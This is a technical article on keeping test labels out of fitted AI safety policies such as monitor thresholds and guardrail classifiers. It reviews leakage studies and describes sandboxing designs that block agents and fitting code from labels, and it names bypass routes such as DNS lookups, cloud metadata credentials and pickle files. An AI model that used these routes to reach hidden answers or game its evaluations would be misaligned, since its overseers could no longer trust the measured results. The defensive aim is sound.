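# Keeping test labels out of fitted safety policies: access controls, label-perturbation tests and frozen policy files

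## What a fitted safety policy is and how test labels can reach it

A fitted safety policy is a decision rule, with parameters set from labelled data, that allows, blocks, escalates or withholds an AI system's output or action. In the simplest case, a classifier scores each request, and the policy blocks the request if the score reaches a threshold. Developers choose the threshold using past cases that people have marked harmful or benign. The term does not refer to a written document that sets out what a system may do.

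Developers test the policy on cases they held back from fitting. The correct answers for those cases are the test labels. If these labels influence the choice of threshold, directly or indirectly, the result measures how well the policy suits those particular cases and is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones. This is called test-label leakage. The fitted part of a safety policy may be a single number, so one careless line of code is enough to cause it.

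### Three kinds of fitted policy

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a monitor for AI agents that fail silently, stopping short of the goal without raising an error. At each step, the monitor measures how far the agent's activations (the numbers inside the network as it computes) lie, in standard deviations, from their average over a set of successful runs. The largest distance in a run becomes the run's score, to which the monitor can add other signals, such as a failed tool call. The alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold, the (1 − α) quantile of the successful runs' scores. In the main setting, α is 10%, so the monitor may flag one successful run in ten. The average, the standard deviation and the threshold are all fitted to data.

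Guardrail classifiers score text for harm, and the threshold for flagging it can be set with or without fitting. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model that outputs a risk score from 0 to 100, with two ways to turn the score into a decision. The first is a rubric that needs no labelled data and flags text at 20 for strict moderation, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. The second fits the threshold by trying candidates on a small labelled set and keeping the one with the best F1, a figure that combines the share of flagged cases that are harmful with the share of harmful cases that are flagged. A developer who settles on a round number after seeing it do well on several datasets has fitted the threshold too.

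A threshold sets an operating point, which is the share of benign cases flagged (the false-positive rate) and the share of harmful cases flagged (the true-positive rate, or recall). *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses "calibrated" to refer to the operating point, and distinguishes this from probability calibration, which concerns whether about 80% of cases scored 0.8 are harmful. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), for example, recalibrating the threshold on a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4 cut the false-positive rate from 0.040 to 0.008, and recall fell by 6.3 points.

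Some rules have more than two outcomes. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an accept, appeal or abstain rule to decide which updates a language model in training may absorb when the automatic verifier behind those updates is sometimes wrong. The rule accepts a proposed update that scores at or above an upper threshold. An update that scores between a lower threshold and the upper one goes to a second verifier if the budget for such calls has not run out, and is accepted only if that verifier agrees with enough confidence. The rule excludes all other updates. Similar rules govern finished outputs and actions. The guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) lets an agent's action run, asks a human or refuses. The language-model judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches the web when it is unsure and passes the case to a person if the search does not help.

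### What each set of data is for

*Certified by Abstention* (2026) is an unusually clear example of separating the data used to fit a policy from the data used to test it. Its policy accepts a model's worked solution to a problem if a score clears a threshold, and abstains otherwise. The paper uses 30% of the problems for training, 40% for calibration and 30% for testing. It fits the scorer, for instance a small linear classifier on the model's activations, on the training set and then freezes it. It uses the calibration set to choose the threshold and the test set to measure how many of the accepted solutions are wrong.

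Each step needs fresh data because reusing data inflates the results. A scorer separates right from wrong better on its own training cases than on others, so a threshold set on those cases would rest on scores that are too good. Likewise, measuring a threshold on the cases used to choose it would overstate its performance. The term *fitting code* covers everything before the final measurement that can affect the policy's parameters: preprocessing, training, calibration, the choice of checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) and the choice of threshold.

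*Certified by Abstention* splits its data by problem because solutions to the same problem tend to be similar. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project on live concert recordings that split its data incorrectly. Each row held a pair of performances, and no pair appeared in both the training and held-out sets. But the same performance could appear in both, with A in the training pair (A, B) and the held-out pair (A, C).

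### A monitor fitted three ways

Suppose a monitor blocks every case that scores t or above, where t can be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Each harmful case it misses adds 5 to the loss, and each benign case it blocks adds 1. The developers have twenty labelled cases.

| Set | Scores of harmful cases | Scores of benign cases |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.55, 0.6 |
| Test | 0.95, 0.8, 0.75, 0.72 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.4, 0.45, 0.48, 0.65 |

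Counting the errors at each threshold gives the costs.

| t | Calibration cost | Test cost | Cost on both sets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Fitting on the calibration data gives t = 0.3, because any higher threshold misses the harmful case at 0.4, which adds 5 to the loss. On the test set, this policy catches every harmful case but also blocks all six benign ones, for a loss of 6. Fitting on the pooled data gives t = 0.5 and a test loss of 1, and fitting on the test data alone gives t = 0.7 and a test loss of 0.

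With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor has a test cost of zero but misses two of the four harmful calibration cases. The test cost of 6 is higher, but it is the only one of the three that comes from cases that played no part in choosing the threshold. This doesn't show that 0.3 is the best threshold to deploy, and twenty cases are too few to tell which one is. Developers can reasonably pool all their labels for a last refit before deployment, as long as they find new labelled cases before they claim to know how well the refitted policy works.

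### Label independence

The calibration fit has a property that the other two fits lack. Somebody could relabel all ten test cases at random and it would still return 0.3. To state this in general, write the whole fit as a function F(D, X, y, s), where D is the data the fitting code may use, X the test inputs, y the test labels, and s the random seed and software environment. The output is the fitted policy. Label independence requires

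F(D, X, y, s) = F(D, X, y′, s) for all y and y′.

The equation compares policies and leaves test scores aside. Under other labels the same policy will of course score differently.

Label independence has to hold for all possible test labels, because a leak can leave a particular result unchanged. The documentation of *foldguard*, a Python package released in August 2026 for catching such leaks, includes a demonstration by its author in which the pipeline keeps whichever checkpoint scores best on the test data. For four of ten seeds, selecting on validation data would have kept the same checkpoint, so the leak made no difference. Label independence still fails for those four seeds, because other test labels could have led to a different checkpoint.

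"All else equal" must not hold fixed anything in the pipeline that derives from the test labels. Suppose a cached file was computed from those labels last month. If the file counts as part of D, swapping y for y′ leaves it unchanged, and the equation holds despite the leak. Anything derived from the test labels therefore has to change when they do. Where a fit varies from run to run even with the seed fixed, equality can only mean that both sides have the same distribution of policies.

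This equation closely resembles noninterference, a computer security property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed in 1982. Noninterference requires that one group of users' actions have no effect on what another group can observe. For a program, that means changing the secret inputs must not change the public outputs. Here the test labels are the secret input and the fitted policy is the public output. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a probabilistic version for programs that call language models, whose answers vary from one call to the next.

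Two leaks in CaMeL, a system that stops untrusted data from steering an agent, can occur almost unchanged in fitting scripts. In one, CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret-dependent branch assigns to it, but only if the program takes that branch. If the program skips the assignment, the variable keeps its old value and goes unmarked, although that value now reveals information about the secret. Similarly, a fitting script might start at t = 0.5 and overwrite t only when the test cost is too high. When the test cost is low, no line writes a value derived from a label, but the final t = 0.5 still depends on the labels.

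The other leak occurs outside the tracked program, in an ordinary retry loop. Each attempt reveals whether the security check blocked it, which is one bit of information. Most such guarantees allow a leak of one bit per run, but Garby and colleagues point out that a program that adapts each attempt to the last result can extract the entire secret one bit at a time. An evaluation service that returns only "pass" or "fail" has this weakness whenever developers can submit as often as they like.

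### What the property does not cover

Label independence lets the fitting code read the test inputs. A stricter rule forbids this too, so the policy must stay the same for any test inputs X′ and labels y′. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which studies image classifiers that may decline to answer, follows the stricter rule when choosing its candidate thresholds, using neither the calibration set nor the test set. One comparison by Hu and colleagues meets only the weaker rule. It ranks held-out records by their observed scores, selects enough of them to reach a target share, and rescales the selected updates by a factor computed from those same records. It uses no labels until the actions are recorded. But the outcome for one record depends on which others are in the batch, so the result describes a batch procedure and can't be taken as a result for a rule that handles new cases one at a time.

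The property also doesn't cover benchmark text in a model's pretraining data. The language model underlying a guardrail may have been trained on the benchmark, including its answers. Its weights would then depend on the test labels, but the definition treats them as a given part of D because the fitting code starts from them and pretraining the model again for every y′ is impractical. The equation can therefore hold exactly even when contamination makes the score too high. Detecting this contamination requires other tools, such as the probes of a model's internal activations in *Excess Separability* (2026).

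A third confusion is with monitors that go by the name "label-free". Naagarajan and Streif define the term precisely. Let B be a set of trusted runs, meaning runs that succeeded. A monitor is label-free if its parameters and its threshold are functions of B alone, with no failure label entering any computation up to and including the choice of threshold:

θ = Ê(B) and θ_thr = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores D(b) for b in B,

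where Ê is the fitting procedure and D(b) the score of run b. They prove that adding up several signals with equal weights keeps a monitor label-free, since every fitted quantity is still a function of B. Weights tuned against failure labels break the property, even after a single training step.

But success is itself a label, and it determines which runs enter B. In the main experiment, the trusted runs are the 64 successes among the 660 runs that the monitor goes on to score. Leave-one-out scoring removes the most obvious bias by excluding each run from its own reference set, but it does not make the monitor independent of the labels. Relabeling one success as a failure removes a member of B, which can shift the average, the standard deviation and the threshold. In deployment, the scored run is new and lies outside B, so this objection no longer applies.

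How much the composition of B matters depends on the signal. When Naagarajan and Streif made failed runs 30% of a smaller trusted set, the activation-based detector's AUROC, the chance that a random failure scores above a random success, barely changed, going from 0.842 to 0.849. The AUROC of a detector based on the run's text fell from 0.857 to 0.753. AUROC does not depend on any threshold, though, so these numbers don't measure how far the alarm itself would shift.

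### The routes in

The simplest way for test labels to reach a policy is for the fitting pipeline to read them directly. Inputs and labels often sit in one table, so a step that runs before the split, such as a filter that keeps the features most correlated with the label, also reads the test labels. Mixing the training and test sets has the same effect. *VStress* (2026) deliberately mixed them as an audit, and the measured score rose by 0.0177.

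More often the split is correct and the leak comes afterwards, through a choice. The documentation of *foldguard* lists three such leaks:

- keeping the checkpoint that scored best on the test data
- fitting the calibrator, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, on the labels that the developers then report against
- picking the threshold with the best F1 on the scores they are about to publish

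None of these looks wrong in the modelling code, because test data is meant to be used for computing scores. The score becomes a problem when it changes what the pipeline does next.

Some published papers openly select thresholds on the test set. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which is about catching faulty mathematical proofs, does this for its main results. Its appendix reports results with properly selected thresholds, chosen on 100 valid solutions to other problems from the Putnam competition, with a target of rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions. The baseline method, a vote among 16 judgments, then required more than 16 votes to reject a solution, which is impossible, so it caught none of the 58 invalid solutions. The paper's own method caught 45 of them and wrongly rejected 2 of 50 valid ones. A threshold chosen on held-out data can be one that nobody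 would choose after seeing the test results. *SAFETY SENTRY* also sweeps its threshold over the full test set and labels the sweep as after-the-fact analysis. It adds a rerun with a threshold of 0.65, chosen on development data and fixed before a single evaluation on each of two test sets, and its conclusions held.

Record names are a less obvious route for test labels to reach the policy. Suppose the harmful test files are called harm_001, harm_002 and so on, and the pipeline feeds the file path to the classifier along with the text. The classifier's input then contains the label. Sorting by record name can also leak labels. In the batch comparison described above, Hu and colleagues break ties between equal scores by item ID, which is harmless while the IDs carry no meaning. If all the harmful records had been numbered first, the label would have decided every tie between a harmful and a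 benign record.

Cached files can carry test labels into later work. Under Meiklejohn's rule, a derived file inherits the role of the data behind it, so a threshold from a sweep over test outcomes counts as test data wherever it is used. The concert project deleted 1,120 derived files after two failures. One was a leak and the other was a faulty definition of what to measure, but the surviving records do not show how many files belonged to each. An integrity check had passed before the problem was found. It compared a value in a manifest with one it recomputed from a cached baseline, and the two matched because both came from the same contaminated computation.

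The last route is through people and, more recently, AI agents that work on the code. A developer learns from the test results that the model confuses two songs, adds a rhythm feature, adjusts a threshold slightly and runs the test again. The test labels have then changed the system without ever being used in training. An agent that reads the evaluation report and proposes the next version does the same thing faster. In the notation above, the person and the agent are part of F, and a person can't repeat the work with different labels and no memory of the first set. Software does not help much here. According to the *foldguard* documentation, no runtime tool can detect a threshold that somebody chose by looking at a plot.

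According to Meiklejohn, test data that somebody has looked at can still be used for unrelated questions, debugging or training. It can no longer be used to confirm the system whose design it influenced, or any later version that inherits the design choice. Starting a new code branch or handing the script to a different agent does not change this.

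## How much leaked test labels distort the result

How much a leak inflates a result depends on how many policies the pipeline could choose from, how much their errors differ and how many test cases there are. Probability theory gives an upper bound on the inflation, and several audits from 2026 have measured it by comparing leaky and clean versions of the same procedure. Most of these audits concern ordinary classifiers and anomaly detectors, and of those described here, only *VStress* tests a rule for accepting or abstaining.

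### The margin of error before and after selection

Suppose developers fix a policy and then score it on n test cases, drawn independently from the same source as the cases it will meet later. The measured error rate ê will differ by chance from the true rate e. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how often the measured rate comes out too low by ε or more:

P(e ≥ ê + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

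Call the right-hand side d, the risk of a wrong bound that the developers accept, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − d,

e ≤ ê + √(ln(1/d) / (2n)).

For n = 1,000 test cases and d = 0.05, the margin is 0.039. If a policy gets 10% of those cases wrong, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that its true error rate is at most 13.9%. The bound holds for any policy, however complicated, as long as the test labels did not influence it. Cases that resemble one another, such as several attempts at the same problem, are not independent and count as fewer than n cases.

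Suppose the developers score 100 policies on the same 1,000 cases and keep the one with the lowest measured error rate. For any single policy, the chance that the measured rate is more than 0.039 too low is still at most 5%. But choosing the lowest rate favors policies whose measured rates happen to be too low on these cases. A valid bound has to hold for all 100 policies at once, so each can be allotted only a hundredth of the accepted risk. Replacing d with d/100 changes ln(1/d) to ln(100/d) and increases the margin to 0.062.

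The smaller margin fails badly in an extreme case where each of the 100 policies decides every case by tossing a coin, and so has a true error rate of 50%. On 1,000 cases, the luckiest policy will typically show an error rate of about 46%. Adding the smaller margin of 0.039 gives just under 50%, and the supposed 95% bound falls below the true rate about half the time. With a margin of 0.062, this happens less than 1% of the time.

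These margins allow for bad luck, and the typical inflation is smaller. If k policies are equally good and their measured error rates vary independently with standard deviation σ, the policy with the lowest measured rate looks better than it is by about 1.5σ for k = 10 and 2.5σ for k = 100. With a true error rate of 20% and 1,000 cases, σ is 0.0126, so the inflation is about 0.019 for ten policies and 0.032 for a hundred. The inflation is smaller when the policies make mostly the same mistakes, falling to about a third of these figures if their measured rates have a correlation of 0.9.

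Choosing a threshold on a single classifier is an especially mild case, since two neighboring thresholds disagree only on the few cases that score between them. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality implies that, with 95% confidence, the measured false-positive rate is within √(ln(40)/(2n)) of the true rate at all thresholds at once, where n is now the number of benign cases. For 1,000 benign cases this margin is 0.043, hardly more than the margin for one fixed threshold. The same formula applies to recall, but there n counts only the harmful cases. With 50 harmful cases the margin is 0.19, so a threshold chosen using the test labels could overstate recall by much more.

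Developers who adapt each attempt to the last result need to correct for every policy they could have reached, not just the ones they tried. If an evaluation service returns only "pass" or "fail", 20 rounds of answers could lead to any of 2²⁰ policies, about a million. A bound that covers all of them at n = 1,000 needs a margin of 0.092. Methods for certified policy selection correct for the number of candidates as part of choosing a policy.

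### Choosing the best of several models

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effect of choosing a model by its test score on 2,047 public datasets, each a table of cases with a yes-or-no label and a median of 1,901 rows across datasets. The 19 model configurations were nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five decision trees. In the leaky procedure, Roth drew k of them at random, scored them on the test set and reported the best score. In the clean procedure, Roth drew one at random and scored it by cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set for a model trained on the rest.

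| Configurations tried (k) | Mean change in AUROC | Datasets where AUROC rose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | 20% |
| 2 | −0.002 | 33% |
| 5 | +0.022 | 84% |
| 10 | +0.040 | 92% |
| 15 | +0.043 | 92% |
| 19 | +0.044 | 92% |

With k = 1, there is nothing to select. Both procedures draw one configuration at random, so the mean difference should be about zero. The first row instead shows −0.021, which would mean that peeking at the test set lowers the score. Roth attributes this to noise, since a single test score is less stable than a cross-validated one. But that kind of noise averages out over 2,047 datasets, and the difference is about 25 standard errors from zero. More likely, cross-validation gives somewhat higher scores for the same models. If that offset is present at every k, choosing the best of ten adds about 0.061 rather than 0.040.

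Some of the gain from choosing a configuration by its test score is real, because the configuration that scores best is often better than one drawn at random, and part of its lead will last on new data. To measure the luck, Roth trained models with ten different random seeds and reported the best score. If no seed is truly better than another, the gain from picking the best seed is all luck. By that measure, luck accounts for about 90% of the gain from choosing among ten configurations at the median dataset size. At 10,000 rows, choosing among configurations still adds 0.039 but choosing among seeds adds only 0.005, so most of the remaining gain reflects real differences between models.

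The estimate that 90% is due to luck is uncertain. Roth did not check whether seeds differ in quality, and gives two values for the best of ten seeds: 0.045 in one experiment and 0.016 for random forests in another. Using the smaller value would bring the share due to luck well below half. The gain from seeds also drops from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000, whereas noise that shrinks with the square root of the sample size would have fallen only to 0.037. The larger sizes also use a different group of datasets. The study has a single author, nobody has replicated it, and the raw results are not yet public. There is good evidence that selection inflates scores at ordinary dataset sizes, but the split between luck and quality is much less certain.

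The same study also covers stopping training when the test score is best, a common leak in neural network training. This added 0.008 to the score on average and raised it on 76% of the datasets.

### Leaks with and without labels

In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) compared leaks that use the test labels with leaks that use only the test inputs, on six public and two synthetic datasets. Each leaky run had a matching clean run with the same split and model type, giving 600 pairs across eight datasets, five leaks, three model types and five splits. A point here means 0.01 of AUROC.

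| What the leaky pipeline did before splitting or training | Used test labels | Mean change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced each category with its average label | Yes | +2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Selected features by their link to the label | Yes | +1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Copied a fifth of the test cases into the training set | Yes | +1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Rescaled the features | No | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
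| Filled in missing values with medians | No | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

The leak with the largest effect was target encoding, which replaces a category such as a postcode with the average label of the cases in it. Sharma used a random category unrelated to the labels, so any systematic gain was false. If a category has c cases and the average includes the test cases, each test case's own label makes up roughly 1/c of the number the model receives, so the inflation should be worst for small categories. For logistic regression, the inflation was 5.87 points with about two cases per category, 2.87 with five and 0.61 with fifty. A monitor that scores requests partly by the past harm rate of the sender's account would have the same weakness if that rate included test cases, especially for accounts with few requests.

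The result for feature selection depends a lot on the study's design. Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each dataset and then kept no more than 25 columns, which made it easy to select columns that matched the labels only by chance. Roth found a similar pattern without adding noise. Selecting features before the split raised AUROC by only 0.001 on 72 datasets with fewer features than rows, but by 0.018 on 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows. Activation-based monitors can easily have that many features per row, because a language model's activations may have thousands of dimensions while the labeled runs number in the hundreds.

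The distortion also depends on the type of model. Copying test cases into the training set raised AUROC by 2.55 points for the random forests but only 0.65 points for logistic regression, probably because a forest can memorize individual cases more easily.

Both studies found almost no effect from rescaling features on the full dataset, the mistake that textbooks warn about most. This supports protecting test labels first, but it doesn't show that all label-free preprocessing is safe. Both studies split independent cases at random, and Sharma cites earlier work by Moscovich and Rosset showing that label-free steps can bias a validation score in either direction.

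### Detectors selected on the attacks used to test them

Intrusion detectors are more like AI monitors than these tabular classifiers are, although they look for attackers on computers rather than misbehavior by AI systems. Many learn what normal activity looks like, score new activity and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examines the released code of nine detectors that track how a computer's processes, files and network connections interact.

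Four of the nine used the test set's attack labels directly:

- Orthrus and Velox kept the checkpoint with the best test metrics.
- ThreaTrace used test precision and recall to decide whether to accept a trained model.
- MAGIC took its alarm threshold from the test set's precision–recall curve, although its paper describes a threshold based on the false-positive rate for benign activity.

MAGIC's preprocessing also removed training data connected to labeled attack nodes. The selection rules for four other detectors did not directly use attack labels. The last detector, Kairos, has hard-coded cutoffs with no record of where they came from, so Moon and colleagues classified it as opaque rather than assume a leak.

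They then measured how much checkpoint selection affected the scores of two detectors, Orthrus and Velox, on CADETS and THEIA, two computers in a public dataset of simulated attacks. For each detector and computer, they had 40 trained copies with seven saved checkpoints each, and changed only the rule for choosing the checkpoint. The score is attack detection precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector's top-ranked alerts cover every attack campaign with few false alarms. For Velox, they first fixed an unrelated bug.

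| Detector and computer | Checkpoint with the best test score | Checkpoint chosen on the other 39 copies' test scores | Final checkpoint | Drop from best to final (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS | 0.526 | 0.257 | 0.280 | 0.245 (0.178–0.323) |
| Velox, CADETS | 0.334 | 0.217 | 0.179 | 0.155 (0.108–0.201) |
| Orthrus, THEIA | 0.565 | 0.311 | 0.274 | 0.292 (0.218–0.369) |
| Velox, THEIA | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.423 | 0.331 (0.239–0.426) |

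Each detector lost roughly half its score without the test labels. The gain from using them came mainly from picking, for each copy, whichever checkpoint happened to suit these attacks. If training had simply gone on too long and an earlier checkpoint was better for every copy, a checkpoint chosen on the other 39 copies should have kept most of the gain. Instead, it scored within 0.04 of the final checkpoint every time.

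Most losses are smaller than this. Moon and colleagues also compared 30 configurations from nine families of detectors on three computers. The final checkpoint scored lower than the test-selected one in 26 of them, but the median drop was only 0.032. A drop of that size can still be a large part of the score, because 16 of the 30 configurations scored 0.05 or less at the final checkpoint. The way alarms are counted can affect a score even more than a leak does. ThreaTrace's precision on CADETS is 0.938 if alarms near a labeled attack count as correct, but only 7 of its 994 alarms are themselves labeled as attacks.

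Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, found the same practice in software that detects unusual graphs, such as molecules with an abnormal structure. The 12 detectors they studied, from a benchmark called UB-GOLD, train only on normal graphs, but the benchmark's code keeps the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC. The UB-GOLD paper discloses tuning hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) on the test set and describes its results as upper bounds, but it does not mention the checkpoint rule. Of 14 other code bases Lu and Yan examined, eight used test labels to choose checkpoints or hyperparameters, five did not, and they could not determine whether the last one did.

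Across nine datasets, using test labels to choose the checkpoint raised mean AUROC by 5.12 points (95% interval 3.97 to 6.24) compared with the final checkpoint of the same training run. The gain over a checkpoint chosen on held-out normal graphs was 4.13 points. Where the normal graphs and the anomalies came from different datasets, the gain over the final checkpoint was 9.84 points. In a separate comparison, tuning hyperparameters on the test set added 1.53 points over the default settings. All these runs kept the original test evaluations, which share a random-number generator with training and so can also affect the model.

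CVTGAD and SIGNET were the top two detectors under every checkpoint rule. CVTGAD led 76.1 to 74.7 with checkpoints selected on test labels, but SIGNET led 71.6 to 71.1 with checkpoints selected on held-out normal graphs. The leak would not have changed a reader's shortlist of two, but it might have changed which detector they chose as the best.

Lu and Yan also separated the benefit of choosing a better checkpoint from the effect of an inflated score, more directly than Roth did. They split the test graphs in half, chose a checkpoint on one half and scored it on the other, and repeated this for 200 different splits on eight of the datasets. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 2.86 points on the half not used to choose it. Choosing and scoring on the same half added another 3.64 points, a little over half of the total gain of 6.50 points. The 2.86 points reflect better checkpoints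 for this benchmark, but finding them still required labeled anomalies, which developers in this setting are not supposed to have.

In another check, they shuffled the test labels so that they had nothing to do with the graphs, and again took the best checkpoint. It scored 3.80 points above the final one. Picking the highest of many noisy scores was enough to produce an apparent improvement, even with no signal to find. The shuffled version ignored the benchmark's early-stopping rule and so had more checkpoints to choose from, which is one reason not to conclude that 3.80 points of the original gain were noise.

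### Thresholds and accept-or-abstain rules

AUROC and attack detection precision depend only on how a detector ranks cases, so these studies can't show what happens when test labels leak into the threshold alone. A calibrator that keeps the scores in the same order cannot change AUROC, even if it changes the share of cases above a given cutoff. This limits what we can learn from Roth, who fitted a calibrator on the full dataset and found a change of only 0.001 in AUROC. Sharma lists threshold tuning among the leaks of highest concern but does not test it, and Moon and colleagues did not measure how much MAGIC gained from having its threshold chosen on test data.

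*VStress* comes closer, because it scores decisions. Its system combines several automatic verifiers' verdicts on whether an answer is correct, and abstains when they are not convincing enough. It sets the operating point on 128 calibration items. The audit compared properly separating these items from the held-out ones with deliberately mixing the two. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on correct answers and on incorrect ones, was 0.8017 with separate sets and 0.8194 with mixed sets, a difference of 0.0177. A third arrangement, which split the items by time, gave 0.7926.

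Balanced accuracy rose by 0.0177, as it might with a leak, but the evidence is weak. *VStress* gives no interval for the difference, and 0.8194 lies inside the clean result's 95% interval of 0.7754 to 0.8280, although a paired comparison on the same items might be more precise than that interval suggests. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the abstention threshold. The paper computes balanced accuracy before any abstention, and in a separate experiment the score stayed at 0.7770 for every threshold tried, while the share of items accepted fell from 100% to 13%. The rise probably came from something else in the calibration, such as the choice of verifiers, or from a difference in the items scored.

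Leakage does little harm when the options perform similarly or the score is already near its maximum. In Sharma's experiments, target encoding added 9.79 points on a survey about extramarital affairs, where the average clean AUROC was 0.703, but almost nothing on a wine dataset, where it was already 0.997. A leak is also harmless when clean data would have led to the same choice, as in some runs of the *foldguard* demonstration. A large test set shrinks the part of the gain that comes from luck.

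Rankings also often stay the same. Orthrus beat Velox on CADETS and lost to it on THEIA under every selection rule Moon and colleagues tried, even though the scores fell by about half. A stable ranking may be enough for choosing between two detectors, but a safety policy more often has to meet an absolute limit, such as missing no more than 5% of harmful actions, and a very small leak can decide whether it passes. On a test set with 50 harmful cases, lowering the threshold just enough to catch two more can reduce the miss rate from 8% to 4%.

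## Storing test labels where the fitting process cannot read them

Most of the leaks described so far require the fitting code to read a test label, or a file made from one. Developers can prevent these leaks by running the fit under an account that cannot read the labels. An accidental attempt to read them then causes an error instead of an inflated score. A separate process, the evaluator, holds the labels and scores the finished policy. Its replies also reveal something about the labels, so they need limits too.

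### Separating the fit from the labels

A working design for a monitor with a fitted threshold has six steps:

1. Split the labeled cases once and record which ones went into the test set.
2. Move the test labels to storage that only the evaluator's account can read.
3. Create another account for the fit, with no permission to read that storage and no network access.
4. Replace record names with identifiers that carry no meaning.
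5. Run the fit and have it write the policy to an outbox, a folder that the evaluator can read.
6. Run the policy on the test inputs, save its decisions, and only then let the evaluator join them to the labels.

Splitting the data only once matters because a second split moves old test cases into the fitting data and already fitted cases into the test set. Even a single split can leave related cases on both sides. Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration*, built 494 pairs of database code and written descriptions to test whether language models can spot errors in the descriptions. They put all pairs that share the same code in the same half of the split. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, a paper on records that let an auditor check an agent's claims, compare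 documents, claims and task families across the sets and throw out the test metrics if anything overlaps. Their near-duplicate check compares fingerprints of normalized text, so it would miss a paraphrase.

Moving the labels stops the fitting code from reading them directly. The usual problem is leftover copies of the original table, which may survive in a backup, a notebook's saved output or a code repository's history. Anyone who can open an old version of the repository can still get a deleted file.

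Caches are harder to find because they don't look like labels. *MMLA* (2026), a design proposal for a learning system, gives the example of a feature store computed from complete episodes that later returns only a short list of numbers. The numbers have the type "prefix feature", which suggests that they come from the early part of an episode, but they also depend on what happened afterwards. Checking the fields alone would not reveal this. The safest remedy is to delete every derived file after moving the labels and rebuild it under the account that runs the fit, so that the rebuild fails if any step needs the test labels.

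*RecreationWorld* (2026) is a set of environments in which agents recreate existing software. On macOS, it keeps the original software and the test suite in folders that only their owner can open, and it runs the agent under a different account. A firewall blocks all network traffic except a few connections the system needs, because an agent with internet access could download the original. The labels of a public safety benchmark are just as easy to download. The firewall permits domain name lookups, which can carry small messages to and from an outside server, so even a short list of exceptions needs checking.

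Making a folder read-only does not prevent the fitting process from reading test labels stored in it. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict security settings, makes the system and home folders read-only. This stops an agent from changing the files, but it could still read any labels stored there unless other permissions prevented it.

Permissions also fail when the fitting process can use someone else's credentials. A training job may inherit the developer's cloud login, and on many cloud machines any program can request temporary credentials from a network address called the metadata endpoint. *Permission Denied* blocks this address and private network ranges, and checks that permitted domain names don't lead to blocked addresses. Probes confirm that the restrictions work before the agent starts. Containers are meant to isolate a program from the rest of the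 machine, but a developer may expose the labels by mounting the whole project folder into one for convenience.

Developers often have administrator access to their own machines, which lets them read every file. File permissions then prevent accidental access to the labels but not deliberate access. Encrypting the labels helps if only the evaluator's operator has the key, and it also protects any backups made afterwards. Keeping the labels on a machine that another team or organization runs gives stronger protection.

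Meaningless identifiers prevent record names from revealing test labels. Grynets and colleagues built a benchmark whose original record names identified the clean records and gave the exact type of error for the others. They replaced each name with a hash, a short string computed from the inputs, and don't send the hash to the model either. *Generalist Vision-Language Models for Fast Radio Burst detection* (2026), which tests whether models can recognize brief radio signals from space in images, uses names such as sample_000000.png and reserves the list of true labels for the evaluation code.

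Numbered names are safe only if the developers shuffle the records first. Hashing the old name is also weak, since anyone can hash harm_001, harm_002 and so on and look for matches. Random identifiers avoid both problems.

An identifier cannot hide a pattern in the inputs. Grynets and colleagues found that a rule based only on the length of a description reached a balanced accuracy of 0.88, while the three language models scored 0.87, 0.89 and 0.81. Access controls would not change this result, because every policy may see the description and therefore its length. Fixing this weakness requires writing better test cases.

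The fitting process can write its policy to the outbox but cannot read anything back. However, opening the policy file can expose the labels. Python's pickle format, a common way to save models, can run arbitrary code when a file is loaded. If the evaluator loads such a file under its own account, that code can read the labels. The policy should therefore run under a third account that can read the test inputs but not the labels, again with no network access. The evaluator then needs to read only a list of identifiers and decisions.

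Before joining the labels, the evaluator in *Actions with Receipts* checks that every row identifies its run, record and policy and includes a digest of the recorded steps. Rows that it cannot match stay in the results as missing outcomes. Dropping them would make a policy that crashed on difficult cases look better than it is.

### Four implementations compared

Four recent systems keep answers away from AI agents in different ways. The storage problem is the same as for fitted safety policies, although none of these systems fits an alarm threshold.

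*Actions with Receipts* keeps the labels in a separate file that it does not load into the policy's process. The evaluator matches them to the records by an opaque ID after the system has saved, reloaded and rechecked the run. The researchers inserted a field of evaluator-only data into 16 saved records, and the verifier rejected all 16. The verifier can therefore catch a label field in a saved record, but a process can read a label without recording it. The guarantee also assumes a trustworthy runner and logger. Keeping the file out of the process protects well against accidental reads, but stopping code that searches for the file also requires denying the account permission to open it.

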